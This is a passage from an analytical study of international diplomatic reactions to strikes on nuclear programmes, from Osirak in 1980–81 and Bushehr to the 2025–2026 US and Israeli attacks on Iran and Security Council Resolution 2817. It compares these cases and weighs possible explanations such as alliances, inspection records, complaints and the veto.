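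On 20 November the IAEA's Board demanded that Iran report "without delay" on its enriched uranium and its damaged sites. Iran responded by declaring the Cairo agreement over. Iran had still not supplied the information when the United States circulated another draft resolution in 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Draft Resolution at IAEA Demands Iran Open Up on Sites*.

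## Why did the Security Council condemn Iran, and not its attackers, in 2026?

The Security Council condemned Iran in March 2026 because Iran had fired missiles and drones at seven neighbouring states that had not attacked it, and because those states asked the Council to address only those attacks. Governments that disagreed about the American and Israeli attack on Iran could still agree about Iran's attacks on its neighbours. The United States would almost certainly have vetoed a resolution condemning itself, but it did not have to, because Russia's rival draft named no country and won only four votes.

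### A war with several aims

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February. Their opening strikes killed Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and many other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). As in June 2025, the attack interrupted Oman-mediated talks between Washington and Tehran. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that day that the attack had squandered a chance for diplomacy, according to UN Türkiye's *Bombing of Iran and retaliatory strikes ‘a grave threat to international peace’*.

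Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, told the Council that the strikes were meant to dismantle Iran's ballistic missiles, weaken its navy, disrupt the arming of allied militias and ensure that Iran could never threaten the world with a nuclear weapon. The US State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026) later gave a similar list, also ending with nuclear weapons, and neither list included killing Iran's leaders.

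It was unclear at first whether the attackers had bombed any nuclear sites. On 2 March Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told its Board that he had no indication that they had, according to Business Recorder's *No sign Iran’s nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says* (2026). Moments later Iran's envoy said that the attackers had hit one the day before. When Reuters asked him which, he answered "Natanz" and left, according to Arab News' *No sign Iran’s nuclear sites were hit, IAEA says* (2026). The strikes of June 2025 had already damaged Natanz.

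The IAEA was more worried about the Bushehr power station. In early April, Iran reported the fourth strike near the plant in recent weeks and said a fragment had killed a guard, according to UN Geneva's *UN nuclear agency chief ‘deeply concerned’ by reports of latest attack* (2026).

The war fits only partly into a comparison of strikes on nuclear programmes. A government that condemned Israel in 1981 was objecting to the destruction of one reactor. One that condemned the attack in 2026 might have been objecting to the killing of a head of state, or to a war that could close the Gulf to shipping. Governments that approved had mixed motives too. But the attackers used the nuclear programme to justify the war, and their supporters repeated that reason before any other. The reactions are therefore evidence of how far governments will accept a nuclear threat as justification for an attack, even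 one that goes well beyond addressing that threat.

### Who supported the attack, and who objected

On the first day of the strikes, the prime ministers of Canada and Australia, Mark Carney and Anthony Albanese, openly supported the United States in acting to keep Iran from getting a nuclear weapon and from threatening international peace. Just Security's *International Reactions to Military Strikes on Iran* (2026) quotes their nearly identical statements. Neither quoted sentence mentions Israel or self-defence.

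The leaders of Britain, France and Germany said in a joint statement that they "did not participate in these strikes" but were in close contact with the United States and Israel. They reaffirmed their commitment to regional stability and to protecting civilians. These remarks fall near the middle of the scale used here, between silence and concern, because the three leaders neither excused nor criticised the attack.

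French, British and German representatives were less neutral about Iran. In the Council on 28 February, France's ambassador complained that Iran had passed up the chance of a nuclear agreement and reduced its cooperation with inspectors. James Kariuki, for Britain, urged Iran to stop its strikes and its "appalling" behaviour, and said British aircraft were already taking part in defensive operations in the region. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, who had praised Israel's "dirty work" in 2025, said this was not the moment to "lecture" allies. That gave Germany a reason not to ask whether the allies were in the right, though Merz did not claim that they were.

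Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, rejected the attack as unilateral military action. Spain had taken a similar position on the Osirak strike. Italy was more cautious at first, but in March its prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, described the intervention as outside international law. Both countries belong to NATO and host American bases, so states that depended on the United States could still criticise the attack.

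Just Security pointed out that Britain, France, Germany, Canada and Australia had all voted that same week for a General Assembly resolution supporting Ukraine against Russia's invasion. They evidently had no doubt that the invasion violated Article 2(4). Just Security considered the attack on Iran an equally plain violation, but conceded that condemning it could have seriously harmed their interests. Trump had threatened opponents with tariffs and worse, and Europe still needed American help to defend itself against Russia.

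Russia called the attack "yet another unprovoked act of armed aggression" and a betrayal of diplomacy. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called it "brazen" and said its timing, during negotiations, was shocking. Both governments had also condemned the June 2025 strikes.

The African Union condemned both sides, the attackers for starting the war and Iran for striking its neighbours. Few other governments or organisations took this consistent position, and none of the resolutions the Council voted on in March included it.

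In June 2025, the Gulf monarchies condemned Israel within a day of its attack on Iran. In 2026, Iran was firing at them before they had much chance to condemn its attackers. On 28 February, Bahrain wrote to the Council on behalf of all six monarchies about Iran's missiles and drones.

### What Iran's neighbours asked for

Iran had retaliated within hours against Israel and countries that host American forces. Over the next eleven days it hit airports, energy installations, residential areas and commercial data centres, as well as merchant ships near the Strait of Hormuz.

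Governments could condemn these strikes without deciding who had started the war. If Iran was the victim of aggression by the United States and Israel, as it said, it could lawfully fire at the forces attacking it, and perhaps at a base in Kuwait or Qatar from which they were operating. But it still could not lawfully bomb an airport terminal or an apartment block in a country that had not attacked it.

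Bahrain was well placed to use this because it had been an elected member of the Council since January. It drafted a resolution for the six monarchies and Jordan, and the Council adopted it on 11 March by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining.

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2817 (2026)* condemned "in the strongest terms" Iran's "egregious attacks" on the seven countries. It demanded that Iran immediately stop these attacks and stop threatening its neighbours, including through the armed groups it supports. It also condemned any attempt to close the Strait of Hormuz and took note of states' right to defend their ships.

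Two legal phrases in the resolution are stronger than they may look. It "determines" that Iran's attacks breached international law and were a "serious threat to international peace and security", which is closer to the language of Article 39 of the UN Charter than the Council's wording in 1981. It also calls Iran's strikes "armed attacks" and affirms a right of self-defence against them under Article 51. This made it very hard for Iran to claim that it had fired at the Gulf states in self-defence.

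But the Council imposed no sanctions on Iran and set no penalty for refusing to comply. It had treated Israel the same way after the attack on Osirak.

The resolution does not mention the American and Israeli strikes or the Iranians they had killed. It does not quote Article 2(4), which the Council had quoted in full in 1981. It omits Iran's missile attacks on Israel, and refers to the nuclear programme at most indirectly, by noting earlier Council resolutions on Iran. The sponsors probably left Israel out deliberately. Many Arab and Muslim governments would not have signed a text that defended Israel, and any mention of the fighting between Israel and Iran would have raised the question of who began it.

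About 135 states, or about 70 per cent of the UN's members, co-sponsored the draft. The Online Citizen's *UN Security Council condemns Iran's attacks on Gulf states and Jordan* (2026) cites an Al Jazeera correspondent, Gabriel Elizondo, who thought this was probably a record for the Council. This support is good evidence that governments objected to Iran's strikes on its neighbours, but it does little to show that they approved of the attack on Iran. A government gives up almost nothing by co-sponsoring a draft, and this one was written so that critics of the United States could sign it too.

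Liberia's ambassador made a similar distinction after the vote, speaking also for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Somalia. He said the three countries had supported the resolution, but that the Council must not endorse readings of Article 51 that loosen the limits on using force. He did not name the United States, whose claim of self-defence the Council had received the day before.

### Why China and Russia did not use their vetoes

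China and Russia criticised the text but let it pass. Fu said that the United States and Israel had attacked without the Council's authorisation and must stop immediately. He added that the sovereignty of the Gulf states deserved full respect, but that the resolution did not reflect the "root cause" of the conflict. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, called it "biased and one-sided" and said that anyone who read it without knowing the background would think Iran had attacked its neighbours out of pure malice.

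Elizondo attributed China and Russia's decision not to veto the resolution partly to the number of co-sponsors. With a veto, they would have defied most of the UN's members, including many of the developing countries whose support they want. They would also have offended Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with which both have close economic ties, to block a text that could not hurt Iran much. Fu's remark about the sovereignty of the Gulf states suggests that China, at least, agreed with part of the text.

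China and Russia's behaviour four weeks later supports this explanation. On 7 April they vetoed another Bahraini draft, which encouraged states to coordinate their efforts to protect shipping in the Strait of Hormuz (Brunnstrom, 2026, *China and Russia veto UN resolution protecting Hormuz shipping*). The draft had almost as much support in the Council as the March resolution. Bahrain's foreign minister, Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani, said the Council had "failed to shoulder its responsibility" (Arab News, *Russia, China veto Security Council resolution on protecting Strait of Hormuz shipping*).

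In March the Council had only told Iran to stop. The April draft, even after its sponsors weakened it, might have given foreign navies some political cover for operations against Iran. China and Russia seem to have been willing to let the Council blame a partner, but not to help that partner's enemies act. The United States had made a similar distinction over Osirak.

### Why the ceasefire draft failed

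Right after adopting Resolution 2817, the Council voted on Russia's call for a ceasefire, which Russia described as impartial. Four members voted for it, two voted against, and nine abstained.

| Resolution 2817, condemning Iran | Russian ceasefire draft | Members |
|---|---|---|
| For | For | Pakistan, Somalia |
| For | Abstained | Bahrain, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo, Denmark, France, Greece, Liberia, Panama, United Kingdom |
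| For | Against | Latvia, United States |
| Abstained | For | China, Russia |

Few members voted for the ceasefire draft. France said the same day that the war "must end now", and Denmark appealed for maximum restraint, but both abstained because the draft was vague and because of who had written it.

Bahrain's representative said that the Russian draft's "general tone" did not reflect the dangerous escalation in the region. The draft grouped the country dropping the bombs, the country retaliating and the countries caught in between as "all parties". That suited Iran's friends, but Bahrain had just won a resolution that set it apart from Iran and had no reason to accept a text that put them together again. Kariuki made much the same objection for Britain in *The draft Russian resolution does nothing to address the concerns*, and praised Bahrain's text as grounded in the facts.

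France said the draft was "not a viable basis" for uniting the Council. Britain and Latvia objected to Russia proposing it while at war in Ukraine, and Britain called Russia's position hypocritical. A neutral country might have won a few more votes for the same text, but if it had reached the nine needed for adoption, the United States would have vetoed it.

Russia could have proposed a text that condemned the attackers by name. China would presumably have supported it, and Pakistan might have. But a draft that accused nobody had already fallen five votes short, so one that named the attackers was unlikely to do better. American influence and Russia's poor reputation protected the United States without the need for a veto.

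Iran's ambassador, Amir Saeid Iravani, called Resolution 2817 a "manifest injustice" against the main victim of the war. He told the Council that the American and Israeli attacks had killed more than 1,348 civilians and injured more than 17,000. He also accused the United States, which held the Council's presidency that month, of using the position to obstruct efforts to end the fighting. Israel's representative welcomed the resolution.

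### The American legal defence

On 21 April Reed Rubinstein, the State Department's Legal Adviser, published the administration's longest defence of the war. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026) called the delay of almost two months after the first strikes unusual, but credited Rubinstein with putting the argument on the public record. *US legal adviser says Iran war justified by Tehran's 'aggression' over decades* (Lewis and Zengerle, 2026) noted that a deadline for Congress to approve the war was days away. Rubinstein may therefore have been writing for Congress at least as much as for other governments.

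Rubinstein mainly argues that the United States was already at war in February 2026 and so did not start one. He lists Iranian attacks going back to the 1979 embassy seizure, including the 1983 bombing that killed 241 American servicemen in Lebanon and well over 100 attacks on Americans in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024 by Iranian forces or groups that Iran supports. Iran also fired missiles and drones directly at Israel in April and October 2024. He concludes that Israel and Iran had been at war since 2024 at the latest, and that the United States joined in June 2025 to defend Israel and could also claim self-defence.

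Rubinstein then has to show that the war did not end with the ceasefire of June 2025, and he uses two tests. Under the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, hostilities end when the parties decide to end them and actually do so. The International Committee of the Red Cross looks for a "general close of military operations", after which nobody can reasonably expect the fighting to resume. Rubinstein argues that the ceasefire met neither test, because the parties had signed no agreement to end hostilities and all of them kept planning for another round of fighting.

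Rubinstein argues that if the war was still going on, the United States did not have to show in February 2026 that an Iranian attack was imminent, or that its own attack was necessary and proportionate. He quotes one of his predecessors, Brian Egan, who said in 2016 that a state lawfully fighting an armed group need not reassess imminence before each new strike. Rubinstein adds that the United States would meet the requirements of necessity and proportionality anyway, given the scale of the Iranian threat.

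Each step is open to challenge, and D'Alessandra had already disputed that the two countries were still fighting. The Red Cross test determines how long the rules that protect prisoners and civilians stay in force. Assuming that a war continues until it is clearly over makes sense for that purpose, but much less as permission to start bombing again. Rubinstein denies that he has confused the two issues, but he supports this mostly by repeating that an unfinished conflict is ongoing. Egan was talking about armed groups, and Rubinstein extends the principle to states in a single sentence, without citing any authority.

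His argument would also make ceasefires much less valuable. A state that had once used force lawfully could stop, negotiate for eight months, and then attack again without pointing to any new threat, as long as both sides had kept preparing for war. Iran could make the same argument against the United States.

A similar argument had not helped Israel in 1981, when it told the Council that Iraq was still at war with it.

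Rubinstein's account also differs from what the attackers said on the first day. Waltz told the Council that Iran's missiles and nuclear ambitions were "a grave and mounting danger". Israel's ambassador, Danny Danon, said Israel had acted to stop an existential threat "before it became irreversible". Both described a danger that was still growing, which is how governments usually defend a preventive strike. Under the theory of a continuing war, the United States did not have to argue that preventive strikes are lawful.

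Rubinstein did not entirely give up that argument, however. He says the United States "does not rely on a theory of imminence", but then says that when nuclear weapons are involved, lawyers should judge imminence by weighing the weapons' destructive power, the other side's record and threats, and the chance of a later opportunity to act. In a footnote he says that the last effective opportunity to defend people against an Iranian nuclear attack would come before Iran obtained a weapon. This is a particularly broad form of the last-window argument, since it could apply to a programme years from producing a bomb.

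### The ceasefire, the memorandum and Darkhovin

A ceasefire in April ended the heaviest fighting. On 10 June the IAEA's Board demanded that Iran admit inspectors and account for its highly enriched uranium, but did not yet refer Iran to the Security Council, according to the Associated Press' *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation* (2026).

About a week later, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum of understanding. It gave them an extendable 60-day period to agree on limits to Iran's nuclear programme and the lifting of American sanctions (The Jerusalem Post, *Ceasefire extension is not in the cards for US-Iran talks, official says*).

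On 25 June an Iranian projectile hit a cargo ship in the Strait of Hormuz, and Iran and the United States exchanged strikes for several days before agreeing to stop, according to Reuters' *Iran, US Agree to Halt Attacks and Renew Talks, US Official Says* (2026). On 8 July, 21 days after the deal was signed, Trump said it "is over", The New Region reported.

By 22 July American forces had bombed Iran on eleven consecutive nights, and Iran said it had struck bases in Jordan, Bahrain and Kuwait, according to Xinhua's *Iran denies secret nuclear site* (2026). In March the Council had ordered Iran to stop all attacks on those three countries. Iran maintained that it was aiming at American forces there.

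On 19 July Iran's atomic energy organisation said that American projectiles had hit a nuclear power plant construction site at Darkhovin, in the south-west. Press TV's *Iran condemns US attack on Darkhoveyn nuclear power plant construction site* (2026), from Iranian state media, presented the strike as fact and the site as a peaceful facility under international safeguards. The IAEA said only that it was looking into the reports and that the plant was "in the very early stages of construction", with no nuclear material present at the agency's last visit, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Watchdog Calls for Restraint as Iran Says US Attacked Unfinished*. News agencies attributed the claim to Iran. The strike is plausible, since the United States was bombing Iran every night, but these reports do not establish what the strike hit or whether the United States meant to hit a nuclear site.

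Iran asked the IAEA's Board and its Director General to condemn the United States over a reported strike on the unfinished reactor at Darkhovin, according to Naharnet's *Iran calls on IAEA to condemn strikes on under-construction nuclear site* (2026). The agency first responded by calling for restraint. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Russia's foreign ministry expressed serious concern. In 1981 the IAEA's Board condemned Israel within five days for bombing Osirak, another unfinished reactor. But Osirak was the only target of that raid and Israel had publicly said it was responsible, whereas Darkhovin was one reported hit among many in the fifth month of a war.

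Two days later Trump threatened to strike a mountain in Isfahan province "pretty soon", on the suspicion that it hid a nuclear complex. Iran denied this and said it had declared all its nuclear activities to the IAEA. It warned that it would attack American and allied interests across the region if the United States bombed its nuclear sites.

The Council had reacted faster when a drone struck the Barakah nuclear plant in the United Arab Emirates on 17 May. The drone hit a generator outside the inner security perimeter, started a fire and left one reactor relying on emergency diesel power for about 24 hours. The strike prompted an emergency response from the Council, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). Barakah was a working plant, so an accident there could have released radioactive material, which was not possible at Darkhovin.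 The Emirates also had far more support on the Council than Iran did.

In September the IAEA's Board reported Iran to the Security Council, a step it had avoided in June. A senior Russian diplomat called the resolution "disgraceful", according to Press TV's *Russia slams IAEA board’s ‘disgraceful’ resolution against Iran* (2026). In early November China and Russia warned against renewed military action, while Iran said its contacts with Washington were continuing (The Irish Times, *Iran says contacts with US over ending war continue*, 2026). A week later Trump gave his clearest sign yet that diplomacy might avert another major escalation, according to Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026).

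By early December the talks had stalled. The United States was blockading Iran's ports, Iran still claimed control of the Strait of Hormuz, and the two countries were still exchanging occasional strikes. British maritime authorities counted six incidents involving tankers in the region in three days.

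## What explains the differences between these reactions?

Governments reacted differently to these strikes mainly because their ties to the attacker differed, and because only some of the bombed states forced them to take a position. Ties to the attacker do more to explain how harshly a government speaks. Whether a strike comes to a vote depends more on whether the bombed state complains and has friendly governments that will take up its complaint. Diplomats often mention that state's record with nuclear inspectors, but it matters less than they suggest.

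The strikes on Osirak, al-Kibar and Iran are too few to show by themselves what explains the differences in reaction. Three other cases of attacks on reactors are useful tests: Iran's raid on Osirak in 1980, Iraq's raids on the Iranian power station at Bushehr later that decade, and the American-led bombing of Iraq in 1991. Hardly any government condemned these attacks.

### Iran's raid on Osirak, 1980

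On 30 September 1980, eight days into its war with Iraq, Iran sent four F-4 Phantoms across the border. Two of them dropped low to avoid radar and bombed the Tuwaitha research centre, according to the National Security Archive's blog, Unredacted. The CIA reported the next day that they had hit "only secondary buildings". The Iranians also attacked a power station and cut off Baghdad's electricity for several days, according to USC Dornsife.

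France had about 400 people working on the reactor. The Christian Science Monitor's *For the Record (2)* reported that France's atomic energy commission ordered most of them out and left a handful of volunteers to watch the site. Time's *Attack* reported that Iraq accused Israel of involvement in Iran's raid, which Israel angrily denied. But Iraq did not take the raid to the UN or the IAEA, and neither body condemned Iran.

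Iraq probably had little to gain from complaining about the Iranian raid. The damage was slight, and because Iraq had started the war, a debate about the raid could easily have turned to Iraq's invasion of Iran.

Israel destroyed the reactor at the same site a little over eight months later, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack. The two raids are the nearest thing in the record to an experiment. Iraq's standing with the IAEA was equally good both times, since inspectors had verified its reactor fuel in June 1980 and again in January 1981. Its wider conduct had not improved, as it was still fighting in Iran when Israel attacked. Neither factor can explain why governments ignored the first raid and condemned the second.

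The Israeli and Iranian raids also differed in other ways. Israel wrecked the reactor, whereas Iran had damaged outbuildings, and an Iranian pilot said they might as well have dropped "a sack of rocks". Israel also announced its raid and threatened to repeat it. Iraq complained in every forum it could find in 1981. Iran had been fighting a full-scale war with Iraq, which Israel had not.

The IAEA's complaint in 1981 was that Israel had attacked the safeguards system. Iran had bombed the same inspected site, Tuwaitha, in 1980 and made inspections harder. Gruemm, who ran the agency's safeguards department, recalled in *Safeguards and Tamuz* that Iraq restricted access after the 1980 raid and that inspectors made their next visit at night, using flashlights in some rooms. Yet the paper gives that raid a few neutral sentences and does not name Iran. The agency objected to Israel's raid largely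 because of its motive. Israel had bombed the reactor because it did not trust the inspectors, whereas Iran seems to have treated Tuwaitha as one more target in a war.

### Iraq's raids on Bushehr, 1984–88

A West German company was building two power reactors at Bushehr, on Iran's Gulf coast, when work stopped in 1979. The plant was about 85 per cent complete. Iran said that an Iraqi missile hit the edge of the site early on 24 March 1984 and that fragments damaged a workshop.

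After Iraq attacked an Iranian nuclear power plant, Reza Amrollahi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, asked the IAEA for an emergency meeting of its Board of Governors. The IAEA's *Correspondence Between the President of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran* (1984) contains his exchange with Hans Blix, the agency's director general. Amrollahi cited a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that forbids attacks on nuclear power stations if the attacks could release "dangerous forces" and cause severe civilian losses. Blix agreed that an attack on a peaceful nuclear site was "a very serious matter", but he declined to call a meeting because the plant was unfinished, it held no nuclear material whose release could be dangerous, and seven weeks had already passed. Amrollahi asked in reply whether the Iraqis had checked for nuclear material before they fired.

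Iran then asked for a place on the agenda of the Board's regular meeting in June. The IAEA's *Request by the Resident Representative of Iraq* (1984) records what followed. Iraq's delegate called the attack a fabrication, said that neither country's military communiqués had mentioned it, and proposed dropping the item. Egypt supported him. Amrollahi said that Iran was "entitled to the treatment received by Iraq in similar circumstances", and that it had condemned Israel's 1981 raid even though it was at war with Iraq. He did not mention that Iran had bombed the same site before Israel did. He warned that more attacks could follow if the agency did nothing. No other government spoke, and the Board dropped the item without a vote.

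More attacks followed. Missiles killed a worker in February 1985 and did further damage that March. In an April letter, Amrollahi asked the IAEA to expel Iraq. Iran also circulated the letter to the Security Council, and the United Nations' *Letter Dated 26 April 1985 from the Permanent Representative* (1985) reproduces it. He was angriest about the argument that Bushehr was not under safeguards. Iran had accepted safeguards by joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, he wrote, and the agency would have been inspecting the plant by then if the builders had finished on time. He also accused the United States, Iraq and the Board's chairman of arranging the result in June 1984, though only Iraq and Egypt argue against Iran in the published record.

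Later in 1985, the IAEA's General Conference unanimously adopted an Iranian text declaring that any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility violates the principles of the UN Charter. The text did not mention Iraq. According to Iran's statement in the IAEA's *Request by the Resident Representative of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (1987), Iraq attacked Bushehr again the following July. There is no sign that governments applied the declaration to that attack.

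In the same February 1987 statement, Iran announced that it had moved nuclear material to Bushehr. The move answered Blix's objection and was perhaps meant to frighten governments into acting, since Iran's delegate warned that another attack might spread as much radiation as the Chernobyl accident. Iraq still said that the site held no nuclear material and denied ever attacking it, according to the IAEA's *Statement Made by the Governor from Iraq in the Board of Governors* (1987).

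On 17 November 1987 Iraqi aircraft killed ten people at Bushehr, including a foreign expert, and Iran reported a second raid that afternoon. Iran said in the IAEA's *Telex Messages to the Director General* (1987) that this time an Iraqi military communiqué had confirmed the attack. The agency said the nuclear material there could not pose a significant radiation danger, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Little danger from nuclear plant*, which identified the foreigner as a West German engineer. Meanwhile, the Security Council was calling on both countries to stop the war and did not single out the raids.

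Iran has made much the same complaint since. The Permanent Mission of Iran in Vienna (2026) blamed the "inaction" of the UN and the IAEA for emboldening the United States and Israel.

### The coalition's bombing of Iraq, 1991

The 1991 bombing of Iraq's Tuwaitha nuclear site is a useful comparison because it was not unilateral. In November 1990, after Iraq had seized Kuwait, the Security Council authorised a coalition to use "all necessary means" to get Iraq out and restore peace in the area. The coalition bombed Tuwaitha the following January, and Colin Powell, the top American military officer, announced that Iraq's two working reactors were "both gone".

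The IAEA later wrote that both reactors' fuel had been under safeguards before the war. The physicist Norman Dombey reported in the London Review of Books (1991) that inspectors who returned in May 1991 found that Iraq had not diverted any of it. Iraq had also shut the reactors down before the bombing. The inspectors later found a large secret uranium enrichment programme elsewhere, but other governments had no proof of that in January.

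Bombing research reactors did not obviously help to free Kuwait, and in April 1991 Lord Kennet asked the British government how it had. The minister cited the Security Council's authorisation and said that the coalition had chosen its targets lawfully and had taken care to avoid contamination, but he did not say what the attacks on the reactors had contributed (UK Parliament, 1991). The authorisation to "restore peace" could be read broadly enough to include these attacks, but it would then cover almost anything.

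No government is known to have complained to the UN or the IAEA about the bombing of the reactors, not even Iraq, which had campaigned for years over Osirak. Its ambassador in Vienna said that while the air raids continued, Iraq would not tell the agency what had happened to its nuclear material. By then Iraq had a secret nuclear programme to protect, and it was losing a war that the Security Council had approved.

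### Eight strikes and six possible causes

The table sets the three tests beside the other strikes. "Ties" means how other governments stood towards the attacker.

| Strike | Reaction | Ties to the attacker | Target's record with inspectors | Claim and complaint | Harm to third states | Target's other conduct | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran on Osirak, 1980 | Almost none | Iran had few friends | Good | Iran played it down; Iraq did not go to the UN | French staff left | Had just invaded Iran | No obvious protector for Iran |
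| Israel on Osirak, 1981 | Unanimous condemnation, no penalties from the Council | US ally with many rivals | Good | Israel boasted; Iraq campaigned | One French death | Still fighting in Iran | US ruled out penalties |
| Iraq on Bushehr, 1984–88 | Almost none | Iraq had wide support | No breach found; plant not yet under safeguards in 1984 | Iraq mostly denied it; Iran complained for years | One West German death | Still at war with Iraq | Not tested |
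| Coalition on Iraq, 1991 | Almost none | Large coalition | No diversion known | Coalition announced it; Iraq did not complain | None known | Had seized Kuwait | Council had authorised force |
| Israel on al-Kibar, 2007 | Almost none | US ally with many rivals | Secret reactor | Israel silent; Syria sought no vote | Fuel tanks fell in Turkey | Allied with Iran; meddled in Lebanon | Not tested |
| Israel on Iran, June 2025 | Split | US ally with many rivals | In breach | Both, openly | Aircraft crossed Iraq | Armed groups across the region | US could protect Israel |
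| US on Iran, June 2025 | Split, but milder | Protector of many governments | In breach | Both, openly | Iran fired at a base in Qatar | As above | US could protect itself |
| US and Israel on Iran, 2026 | Split; Council condemned Iran | As above | Had cut off inspectors | Both, openly | Iran hit seven neighbours | Attacked neighbours | US could protect both |

Only the 1981 raid led the Security Council to condemn the attacker, so anything unusual about that raid could be the reason. Eight cases are too few for any statistical method to separate six possible causes. Comparing pairs of strikes is more useful, especially if the comparison includes smaller differences in what governments said.

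### Friends, suppliers and rivals

The two attacks on Iran in June 2025 give the best evidence that ties to the attacker matter. Israel and the United States attacked nine days apart, so Iran's nuclear record was the same both times. In both cases, the United States could also veto any resolution. Japan and five of the six Gulf monarchies condemned Israel but did not condemn the United States, on which they depend for protection. The sixth, Oman, condemned both. The comparison is imperfect because Israel's campaign was much broader and the Gulf monarchies had more reason to fear Iranian missiles by the time the Americans attacked.

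Research on human rights supports the same conclusion. In *The relational politics of shame*, Terman and Voeten (2017) studied a UN process in which members take turns reviewing one another's human rights records and making recommendations. They graded 41,066 recommendations from 1 (praise or a trivial request) to 3 (a demand that the state change its behaviour). They measured how close two countries were by their General Assembly votes, alliances, arms trade and aid. They controlled for how each country generally criticises others and is criticised, and for the gap between the two countries' records on abuses such as torture.

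Terman and Voeten found that states were gentler when reviewing their friends. If a reviewer's UN votes were one standard deviation closer to those of the state under review, its recommendations were 0.13 points milder on average. Formal allies were milder by about 0.05 points. Countries that bought arms from the state under review were milder by nearly 0.1 points, but the study found no clear effect for those that sold arms to it. The finding on arms buyers fits the behaviour of most Gulf monarchies, which buy American weapons.

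These effects are small relative to the 1-to-3 scale, and allies still made 1,454 recommendations of the harshest kind. Dependence may well have a larger effect on reactions to strikes, because a war is much more dangerous than a human rights review. A Gulf government that offends Washington during a war could lose its air defences when it needs them.

Terman and Voeten also found that criticism from friends is more persuasive. States were about six percentage points more likely to accept a recommendation when the reviewer's voting record was one standard deviation closer to their own, and eight points more likely when the recommendation was of the harshest kind. Terman argues in *The Geopolitics of Shaming* that adversaries are quick to condemn but often provoke a counterproductive response, and concludes in Public Seminar that governments shame one another most often where it is least likely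 to work. Israel's reaction in 1981 is a small example. Six months later, Begin was still complaining about the delay of four American jets, not about the Soviet speeches.

Iran's 1980 raid fits this account worst. Iran was holding 52 American hostages at the time, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* says the United States regarded Iran as the main enemy in the area. If rivals are quick to condemn, the United States should have seized on the bombing of an inspected reactor, but there is no sign that it did. Rivals seem to need an occasion to condemn a strike, such as a debate requested by the victim, and Iraq did not provide one.

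### Inspections and complaints

The target's record with inspectors only partly explains the differences. It fits the reactions to Israel's destruction of two unfinished reactors, Osirak in 1981 and al-Kibar in 2007. Iraq had opened its reactor to inspectors and got unanimous support, while Syria had hidden its reactor and got almost none. But Osirak was just as open to inspection when Iran bombed it in 1980, and hardly anyone objected. The reactors that the coalition bombed in 1991 were also under safeguards.

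A target's bad record with inspectors does not always prevent condemnation of the attacker either. The IAEA's Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations the day before Israel attacked in June 2025, and six of the Security Council's fifteen members still condemned Israel. A bad record does seem to let cautious governments talk about something other than the attack, as Denmark did in the Council's debate. It also makes the target easier to punish. Sierra Leone, for example, criticised both attacks on Iran in June 2025, then voted in September to let UN sanctions return.

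Diplomatic reactions seem to depend more on whether the attacker claims the strike and the target complains than on what inspectors found or how much other governments dislike the target. Israel attacked Syria in 2007 and Iran in 2025, and Arab governments disliked both targets. In 2007 Israel was silent, Syria asked for no vote, and Arab governments said almost nothing. In 2025 Israel announced its attack, Iran demanded emergency meetings, and about twenty Arab and Muslim states condemned Israel. They had other reasons to speak up in 2025, since Israel was bombing a much larger country and could have started a regional war. Still, neither the inspectors' findings nor dislike of the target can explain the change, because both would have encouraged silence in 2025 too.

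A complaint looks close to necessary for a formal condemnation, but Bushehr shows that it is far from sufficient. Iran complained for more than three years, sent photographs and missile fragments, and invited inspectors, all without success. Iraq's denials helped to confuse the facts, but they were a weaker excuse for inaction after the November 1987 communiqué. The bigger difference from 1981 is probably that Iraq then had allies who would sponsor resolutions and vote for them, whereas no government spoke up for Iran when the Board dropped its item.

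### Harm to neighbours and the target's own conduct

Harm to third states clearly affects how governments treat retaliation. In June 2025 Iran fired at one American base in Qatar, and the Security Council passed nothing about it. In March 2026 Iran fired at seven countries, and about 135 governments co-sponsored a resolution condemning it. Iran was retaliating against the same two attackers both times, and its relations with the Council's members had not changed much, but in 2026 it hit more countries and its attacks went on longer. However, the ceasefire of June 2025 also came so quickly that the Council had little time to act.

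Harm to third states does not explain reactions to the strikes themselves well. Israel's 1981 raid on Osirak drew the most united condemnation of any strike, although it did little harm to other countries apart from the death of a French engineer. Iraq faced no comparable censure when its 1987 attack on Bushehr killed a West German engineer.

The IAEA does respond more urgently when there is a risk of fallout. Blix saw no need for an emergency meeting when a missile hit the unfuelled Bushehr plant in 1984. By 2026 the plant was running, and his successor Rafael Grossi said that strikes near it "must stop", according to The Standard's *IAEA says strikes near Iran nuclear power plant 'must stop'* (2026). But the agency can express concern about radiation without saying who is to blame.

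Aggression seems to reduce sympathy for a target mainly when the target has already made enemies of the governments that will be voting. Iraq had the world's support after the Osirak raid in June 1981, even though it had invaded Iran and its army was still there. Its seizure of Kuwait in 1990 helps to explain why it had almost no support in 1991.

### The veto and the Council's approval

The reactions to the 1981 Osirak raid show the effect of the veto most clearly. The Security Council, where the United States could veto penalties, imposed none. The General Assembly, which has no veto, called for an arms embargo. The two bodies' different members and powers could also explain this difference, but Iraq's foreign minister blamed the veto for the Council's weak text.

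The veto better explains whether the Security Council penalises a state than whether it condemns one. The United States could have used its veto to protect Israel in 1981, but the Council still condemned Israel. No permanent member had an obvious reason to use its veto for Iran in 1980, yet nobody proposed condemning Iran. In March 2026 the United States did not need its veto, because the Russian draft received only four votes.

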